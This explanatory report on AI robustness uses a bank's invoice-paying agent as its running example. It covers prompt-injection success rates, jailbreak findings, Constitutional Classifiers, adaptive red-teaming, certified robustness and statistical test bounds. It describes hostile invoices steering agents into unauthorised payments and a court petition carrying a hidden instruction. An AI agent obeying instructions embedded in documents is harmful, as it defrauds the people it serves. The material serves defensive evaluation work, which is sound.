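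Suppose the bank's contract requires only that the agent be robust. One laboratory tests the agent on blurred scans and finds 1 failure in 10,000. Another tests it on hostile instructions and finds 1 failure in 20. The contract doesn't specify which result counts, so neither the bank nor the supplier can show whether the supplier complied.

Tamponi and colleagues split the question into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The answer to each depends on how people will use the system. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, even if it wrongly excludes some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may care more about recall, the share of thieves its system detects, and accept false alarms. The changes a system must withstand also differ. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate manipulation,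 which may hardly matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

Two studies of disease detection used the same general type of neural network on medical images but tested different kinds of robustness. One looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested the network against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it could still find signs of tuberculosis in X-rays from the United States. Both measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the change. A hospital that feared tampering would learn almost nothing from the X-ray test, and one with an unusual patient population would learn little from the attacks on the tissue slides.

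In their account, robustness means that the system's performance at its task stays stable. This suits classifiers of medical images but is risky for an agent, since Birch's unsafe agent handled the bank's post almost perfectly overall. For an agent that can move money, robustness should be defined by a specific outcome that must not happen.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards with domain-specific ones beneath them, much as Bisconti and Galisai do, but add a list of relevant perturbations for each domain and a shared repository of tests that providers can extend. A list for banking would stop a supplier from testing only blurred scans. It would work less well against fraudsters, who can read a published list and try an attack that isn't on it.

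### Accuracy, reliability and resilience

Robustness is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs that a system handles correctly. An agent that never paid an invoice would be perfectly robust against unauthorised payments, but its accuracy would be near zero.

Reliability means working as required for a stated time under stated conditions. An agent that never makes an unauthorised payment, even when it receives hostile invoices, is robust in the bank's sense. It is still unreliable if it crashes most Friday afternoons and leaves suppliers waiting until Monday for their money.

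Resilience is the ability to limit the damage and recover once something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent rarely obeys instructions in hostile invoices, but the bank keeps no log of its actions and has no quick way to switch it off. A fraudster who gets through can reuse the same wording for weeks before anyone notices. The agent is robust, but the bank's system as a whole has very little resilience. Article 15 requires both, so evidence of only one is not enough.

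### How engineers make an agent more robust

Adversarial training follows the worst-case formula. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, trains the model to handle them, and then searches again. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a way to automate the search. Human testers could not keep up, so the company trained one model to attack others through self-play, in which models improve by competing. The supplier of an invoice agent could similarly generate many thousands of hostile invoices and train the agent to refuse them. The agent would be best protected against attacks that resemble those it was trained on.

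Training the agent to resist fraud usually makes it refuse some genuine invoices too, because a supplier who has changed banks writes almost the same sentence as a fraudster pretending to be one. If training made the agent hold back 0.5% of genuine invoices, staff would have to deal with about 5,000 more a year. Developers can sometimes avoid this trade-off. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that those two models' resistance to misuse had declined, and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. The bank therefore needs to repeat its tests even when a developer describes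 a new model as an improvement.

Limits on permissions, such as a list of approved accounts, still work after a fraudster has fooled the model, but they make the system somewhat less useful to the bank. If 2% of invoices came from new suppliers or suppliers who had changed banks, staff would have to check 20,000 a year by hand, and those suppliers would wait longer for their money. A dishonest supplier already on the list could still try to get an inflated bill paid.

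Another defence separates trusted from untrusted text. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the contents of an invoice as one stream of text, so it can mistake one for the other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted inputs. A model may still disregard a label marking text as untrusted. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which uses information-flow control. This generally means labelling data by source and enforcing fixed rules, outside the model, about what each kind of data may influence. PYMNTS describes the protection as deterministic. The bank wouldn't have to rely on the model's judgement with such rules, but it would have to write them well. A rule that untrusted text may never influence a payment would stop the agent from working, since the amount due comes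 from the invoice. The bank could take the amount from the invoice and the account number from its own records, but the agent could then no longer handle a supplier whose details are missing.

The remaining method is to put classifiers around the model. An input classifier could examine each invoice before the agent reads it, and an output classifier could examine each payment before it leaves. Both add some delay and computation, and both will stop some genuine payments. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a real case of such screening, in which lawyers in Brazil put an instruction into a court petition telling the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially. The system flagged the command and blocked it. Developers of frontier models use classifiers as one layer among several. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with classifiers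 and later analysis to find abuse the other layers missed.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

The most detailed public evidence about classifiers concerns attacks by the user, whereas the bank's fraudster is a stranger whose text reaches the model inside a document. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give out information its developer trained it to withhold, and a universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a non-expert would need detailed, dependable answers to a long series of questions to do serious harm.

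The team at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. They varied the examples by translating and rephrasing them, then trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other scores the model's answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. If a new danger appears, the team can change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

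Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success until the team found a programming error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered. A bank's system could fail in the same way if its classifier correctly flagged a payment after the payment system had already sent the money.

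The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Anthropic built a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so a reader who combines them with these modest increases will think the practical version was better tested than it was.

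In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in the two-classifier design. They first replaced it with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer together with the prompt that led to it. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. They then built a two-stage cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. False alarms at the first stage are tolerable because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

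The final version replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe also tends to make different mistakes from the external classifier, so a weighted average of their scores catches more attacks than either does alone. The team measured robustness by counting high-risk flaws. A flaw counted as high-risk if it let an attacker extract answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

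| Version | High-risk flaws | Attack attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

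The most convincing result is the saving in cost. The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, down from about a quarter if the previous generation's added cost had not changed. The size of the fall in refusals depends on which system the final version is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the previous-generation system in their comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

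The gain in robustness is less certain. At the cascade's rate of flaws, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 flaws, so finding one in the final version is hardly a clear improvement. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either system, and the final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. According to a footnote, however, experts outside the programme did find one for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final version may not have the same weakness, but surviving a bounty programme is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds.

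The bank can use the refusal rates to make a rough estimate of the staff time needed. If classifiers stopped 0.05% of its 1,000,000 invoices, staff would have 500 to check each year, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each. At 0.38%, they would have 3,800 to check, which would take more than 300 hours. However, the rates come from chat messages, and requests to pay money probably look suspicious more often.

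### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and expert time

The easiest way to measure robustness is to run the same stored attacks against every system. The bank can then compare systems by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and repeat the test after each update. To test robustness to accidental changes, testers can alter an invoice in a way that shouldn't affect the payment, for instance by lowering the quality of the scan, and check that the agent still pays the same amount to the same account.

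Fixed sets of attacks become less useful over time, and developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Gray Swan, a security company, therefore relies on private test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. OpenAI reported in July that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to be informative.

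An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Research in 2025 found that defences that passed fixed tests often failed adaptive ones. Testers who knew the agent's instructions, its permissions and the rules for its approved list therefore provide much better evidence than testers who only replayed old attacks. PYMNTS reports that in an Anthropic test, an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time. If the bank's fraudsters did as well, they would obtain ten unauthorised payments a year.

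In human red-teaming, people invent attacks. Gray Swan (2026) draws on a community of more than 23,000 such testers and builds its benchmarks from their attacks. Red-teaming finds problems that no stored set of attacks contains, but the result depends on the testers' skill, time and motivation. A report that no attack succeeded could mean that the defence was excellent or that the testers made little effort. Anthropic gives separate results for outside red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, so readers can at least see which kind of test produced each number.

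Skilled attackers usually get past a system's safeguards eventually, so some testers measure how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. However, the experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested.

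The increase doesn't apply everywhere. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that the same model could be much easier to attack on subjects other than biology. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies it doesn't control. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack either. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them, so a bank can't assume that the most capable model is the safest one to give access to its payments.

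The bank should compare the expert time needed to defeat a defence with what a fraudster could gain. If an expert charges €100 an hour, 7 hours cost €700, which is little compared with a single €10,000 invoice. The fraudster can also reuse the attack or sell it, and once it becomes public the next fraudster may need only minutes. A defence that takes 7 hours to defeat is therefore useful only if the bank can detect a new attack and fix the weakness quickly.

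### Prompt injection in recent system cards

Developers publish many of their robustness results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Reported resistance to prompt injection has improved a good deal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. According to Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

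These are impressive results, but 0.2% is still twice the rate the bank tolerates. With 1,000 hostile invoices a year, each equivalent to one attempt on the benchmark, the bank should expect two unauthorised payments a year. Real fraudsters might be less skilled than the people who wrote the benchmark's attacks, but they might also be more persistent.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) had reported a similar gap in the previous generation. Everything the bank's fraudster sends is indirect, so at 97.13% the bank would see about 29 unauthorised payments a year. A director who saw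 only the 99.99% figure would expect one every ten years.

A model's robustness also varies with the software around it. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The invoice agent works in a different setting, where it reads documents and calls a payment system, so neither result is a good predictor of its robustness.

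The same caution applies to an attack success rate of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios, but also that OpenAI has acknowledged the problem may never be fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of the company's alignment tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is also true of prompt injection tests, because the attackers may not have tried the wording that works.

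The newest independent figures come from Gray Swan's tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. Gemini's 2.3% can't be reliably ranked against the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July, since the attacks may have changed in between. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's last place on prompt injection is some reassurance that the partnership didn't inflate its score.

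The bank can add controls outside the model. If its model obeys 0.2% of hostile invoices and the approved-account list blocks nine out of ten of the resulting payments, the expected number of fraudulent payments falls from two a year to one every five years, which is well within the bank's tolerance. But the bank also needs an adaptive test to measure how many payments the list blocks, because a fraudster who knows about the list will aim for the payments it allows.

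## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Certified robustness is a guarantee, called a certificate, that no perturbation in a specified set changes a model's output for a given input. With some methods, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. For example, a certificate might guarantee that a classifier will keep labelling a particular scanned invoice "genuine" as long as no pixel value changes by more than 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

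An auditor's certificate is a third party's formal statement that a company or product meets stated requirements, and its value depends on the auditor's competence and honesty. A robustness certificate instead comes from a calculation that anyone with the model and enough computing power could repeat. It also covers much less, usually one model, one input and one range of changes, whereas Alder's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to its whole management system.

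### Bounding the outputs over a whole region

Formal verification treats a neural network as a mathematical function and tries to prove something about every input in a region. Suppose the network gives invoice $x$ the label $A$. To certify that label against changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value, a verifier has to show that

$$f_A(x') - f_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq A \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

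Here $f_A$ is the network's score for label $A$, $f_j$ is its score for any other label, and $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single value.

The verifier can't check every $x'$ separately, so it calculates with ranges. In interval bound propagation, it works out the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take, one layer at a time. For example, a toy network flags an invoice as suspicious when its score is above 0. Its one input, $x$, lies between 0 and 2. It computes $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, x - 1)$, and its score is $a - b + 0.5$. Since $a$ lies between 0 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1, the verifier's lower bound on the score is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This is below 0, so the verifier can't prove that the network always flags the invoice. But the bound is too low, because $a$ is 0 only when $x$ is 0 and $b$ is 1 only when $x$ is 2, so the two can't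 happen together.

The verifier can do better by splitting the range. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $b$ is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. When $x$ is between 1 and 2, $a$ is at least 1 and $b$ is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover every case, which completes the proof. Engineers call this branch and bound, and the best current verifiers combine it with tighter bounds that account for how $a$ and $b$ both depend on $x$.

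Verifying a network is difficult because there are so many cases to cover. Each unit of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$ is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. A verifier finishes only if its bounds let it rule out nearly all of these combinations in large groups. If it runs out of time, it has not shown whether the network is robust.

### Voting over noisy copies

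Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network at all. An engineer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them, and takes the majority vote. The vote acts as a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to this classifier rather than to the original model. In the form that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give for the best-performing version of the method, the label cannot change within a radius of

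$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The radius $R$ limits the total change to the input, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sigma$. The probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label is at least $p_A$, and the probability that it gets the runner-up is at most $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645.

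An attacker who changes the input by a distance $d$ shifts all the noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the winner's share of the vote to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ and raises the runner-up's to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma)$. The radius is the value of $d$ at which these two shares are equal, and solving for it gives the formula.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.95 and $p_B$ is 0.05. Then $R$ = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.82. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. The label won't change if an attacker moves every value by up to 0.82/√3,072, or about 0.015, which is roughly 4 of 255 brightness levels. It also won't change if the attacker moves only one value, by up to about 210 levels.

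More noise can shrink the radius, because the model classifies noisier copies less reliably. If doubling $\sigma$ to 1 cut $p_A$ to 0.7 and raised $p_B$ to 0.3, the radius would shrink to about 0.52. The engineer also has to estimate both probabilities from a sample of votes, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. At 99.9% confidence, the calculation has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstating the radius.

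Smoothing works with almost any model but takes a lot of computation, which many processors can share. With 1,000 noisy copies of each of its 1,000,000 invoices, the bank would have to run the model a billion times a year. Interval methods typically need only one pass per input, but they use a lot of memory on large networks, and engineers usually have to train the network specially to get useful bounds.

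### A standard for proofs, and the networks small enough to prove

The second part of the 24029 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes such proofs in three steps. An engineer first writes a mathematical model of the system, then a mathematical requirement, and then applies a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Statistics can demonstrate robustness, in the view of ISO/IEC, but proving it takes formal analysis. The document describes four kinds of property:

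- Stability means that the output stays the same over a stated domain, for example that an invoice keeps its label when the scan is slightly darker.
- Sensitivity is how far the output moves as the inputs change, and it suits networks that estimate a number.
- Relevance is the order in which the inputs matter. A network that recognises vehicles should perhaps rely on the wheels and not on the road.
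- Reachability is whether a system under the network's control can get into a given set of states, such as a collision. It requires a model of the surroundings as well as of the network.

Relevance differs from the other properties because experts can disagree about whether a network's reasons are acceptable. ISO/IEC suggest settling such disputes by a vote, so the result of a formal method may still depend on human judgement.

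Properties can also be local or global. A local property concerns inputs close to one sample, so proving it there does not prove it for other samples. A global property must hold for every possible input. Global properties are much easier to specify when each input has a physical meaning, such as the distance between two aircraft, than when the inputs are pixels.

Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed standards for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in drones, vehicles and 5G networks. Their report, *D5.4*, lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 as a non-harmonised standard that is optional for the AI Act, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. The project still picked it and the first part of the series for in-depth study from an initial list of 886 standards.

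Aviation researchers have used such proofs for years, because their networks can be small and the authorities expect strong evidence. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the annual competition for verifiers, which still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark. Collins Aerospace contributed another benchmark, in which networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component.

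| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| Camera-based control of a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

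A network's size alone is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is a large network, but the properties for it range from changes to every pixel down to changes to a single pixel, which is a very narrow claim. Transformers, the family that includes modern language models, are hard to verify even when tiny. The models in the transformer benchmark were given fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

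The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It found counterexamples in 1,182 and proved the property in the other 1,982, or 59% of the total. The designers chose many problems for their difficulty, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often networks are robust. Another benchmark gives a better idea of what is given up for robustness. Its creator trained image classifiers specially for certification. Against changes of 2 brightness levels, one of them classified 83.5% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% as correct throughout the allowed range. Against changes of 8 levels, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across the benchmark's six models, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, even with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

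Verifiers are software and can be wrong. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including 94 for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. The organisers can catch a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately. They listed no incorrect results for Vibecheck, the runner-up, but such proofs would be especially useful for it because two researchers built it in two months, mostly by having Claude Opus 4.8 write the code.

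### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen and colleagues subtitled their paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A certificate gives a distance within which no input gets a different label. Researchers often describe this as the distance to the nearest attack, which assumes that the original label was right.
2. In operation, nobody knows whether the label is right. If a fraudster's forged scan wins 95% of the votes for "genuine", it gets the same radius of 0.82 as an honest invoice would.
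3. A certificate therefore cannot show whether somebody has tampered with an input.
4. The guarantee covers only certain changes. An attacker may rotate or shift the image, or stay small by a different measure of distance.
5. Certificates can help attackers, because they reveal where it is pointless to look for a successful attack.
6. People who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences, so certification can end up as "security theater".

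The first three steps are hard to dispute. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, it would have a radius of about 0.34 for every invoice the bank received, including forgeries. The fourth step is also sound, and the worked example shows how much the measure matters. A total radius of 0.82 protects against changes of only about 4 brightness levels per value if an attacker changes all 3,072 values.

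However, these steps are mainly an argument against using certificates as an alarm on live inputs. Before deployment, engineers can test a model on inputs whose true labels they know and measure the share it classifies correctly with a certificate. The 66.0% above is such a measurement, and it shows that the model's worst-case failure rate on those test images is at most 34% for changes within the stated range. No number of failed attacks could establish that limit. The fifth step applies only if the attacker can see the certificates. The sixth is a prediction about how people behave, which the paper supports largely by comparison with research on privacy guarantees.

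Several of the proposed remedies follow from the steps. Cullen and colleagues want developers to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, and to treat certificates as one input to a wider risk management process. They want researchers to report how much time and memory each method needs and how much of it can run in parallel, so that users can choose between methods. They point to the verification competition as a start, although it leaves out randomised smoothing. They call for tests on data that resembles real use, for certificates that cover more kinds of change and more kinds of model, and for open, carefully checked code. A radius should also come with context, since a user who doesn't know how far apart ordinary inputs are can't tell whether a radius of 2 is large or small.

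They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They accept that certificates can improve security, but think the false confidence certificates create is likely to outweigh the gain. For the bank, the net effect would depend on whether it kept its approved-account list after buying a "certified" classifier.

### Why hostile text is harder than pixels

A small change in pixel values usually leaves an image looking the same to a person, so distance between pixels is a rough substitute for difference in meaning. Text has no simple equivalent. A fraudster can divert the money by changing one digit of an account number, while an honest supplier can rewrite a whole covering letter without changing what it asks for. Researchers have built certificates that measure change by the number of edited characters, but by that measure the supplier made the bigger change. The bank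 can't check every possible wording, since a line of 60 characters drawn from 30 symbols has about $4 \times 10^{88}$ versions.

One way round this is to turn sentences into numbers. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, and used a language model to convert every variant into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the variants of a sentence. The verifier tries to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the right label. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen the inputs of larger systems, so the bank might train one to catch requests to change an account number. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a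 fraudster could look for a wording that falls outside every box.

Proofs about language models are at an early stage. ISO/IEC single out self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each part of a text to the others, as the hardest part to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark in which a model writes text, though they cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards a way to bound the values inside large GPT models. Even a better verifier would need a formula for the property it checks, and nobody has one for "does not obey instructions from strangers".

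### Provable limits on what an agent can do

It is much easier to write a formula for what happens to the money. Let $T$ be the set of all texts that an invoice could contain, and $A$ the list of accounts that the bank approved before the invoice arrived. The bank wants

$$\text{payee}(t) \in A \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

An agent can be proven never to pay an account outside an approved list if it can pay only through a server that checks each account number against the list and rejects any that isn't on it. The proof concerns a few lines of ordinary code, so it holds for a language model of any size. It also covers every possible input text, a perturbation set far larger than any verifier could manage for the model itself.

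The bank could go further and split the agent into a planner and a reader. The planner would receive the bank's instructions but never the invoice, and would fix the steps in advance: read the invoice, find the supplier's record, pay. The reader would receive the invoice but have no tools, and could return only a supplier number, an amount and a date. An instruction hidden in the invoice to change the supplier's account number would have no effect, because the plan has no such step and the reader can't add one. Microsoft's information-flow system, FIDES, applies a similar principle.

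Such a design guarantees only the conditions the bank has written down. To limit inflated bills from approved suppliers, the server could also reject any payment above the balance of an open purchase order. A supplier with €4,000 outstanding could then get no more than that amount, whatever he wrote. He could still be paid for goods he never sent, because the formula does not include delivery.

The guarantee also depends on the list being right. An outsider whose account isn't on it gets none of the 1,000 payments he might attempt in a year, so his best option is to persuade a clerk to add it. Suppose all 1,000 attempts became requests to add an account, and clerks wrongly approved 1 in 500. The bank would make two fraudulent payments a year, twice what it tolerates, even though the proof about the server would still be correct.

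## How much a set of test results can prove

The bank can prove which accounts its payment server will accept, but it has to rely on tests for the language model, because nobody can yet prove what a model will do with a stranger's invoice. If testers send the agent 3,000 hostile invoices and see no unauthorised payment, they can calculate the highest plausible failure rate, but they can't conclude that the rate is zero.

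### The bound for zero failures

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails on one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean run becomes less likely as $p$ rises, so the testers look for the failure rate at which it would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

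The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 clean trials, $p$ is 0.000998, so the bank can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 hostile invoices, the rate the bank tolerates. After 300 clean trials, it could claim only that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 100.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate describes the test. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This doesn't mean the tested agent has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, because that also depends on how likely that was before the test.

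The 95% confidence level is also a convention. The bank would need 4,603 clean trials for 99% confidence, but only 693 for 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components.

Even a good agent may fail this test. An agent that fails on 1 invoice in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the bank allows, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the testers see a single failure, they need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If the supplier retrains the agent to correct the failure, the testers should restart the count, because the new version may have faults that the old one lacked.

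The bank should also ask how many times the supplier ran the test. An agent that fails on 1 invoice in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing a single run. If the supplier ran the test twenty times, it would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean run to show customers.

### Repeated attempts

The same arithmetic helps an attacker. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in $k$ tries is

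$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore does little to stop an attacker who can send invoices cheaply and needs only one payment.

A board that wanted at most a 5% chance of any unauthorised payment in a year with 1,000 hostile invoices would need a system that fails on no more than about 1 in 19,500 of them. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58,400 trials without a failure.

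Real attempts are not fully independent. In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so attacks on the easy ones succeed early and further attempts on the rest rarely work. The bank can use the formula as a rough guide for a few attempts, but not for hundreds.

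### Failures too rare to test for

Running three thousand trials is practical, but engineers who build systems that can kill people need much lower failure rates than that many trials can establish. In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish such low rates.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should still expect to wait 114 years.

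Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of a real program as programmers removed its bugs one by one. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after watching a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. Under their model, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

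$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand clean hours thus give an even chance of another thousand. If we count trials instead of hours, the bank's 3,000 clean trials give it a 75% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hostile invoices without an unauthorised payment. Littlewood and Strigini wrote their paper in response to a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

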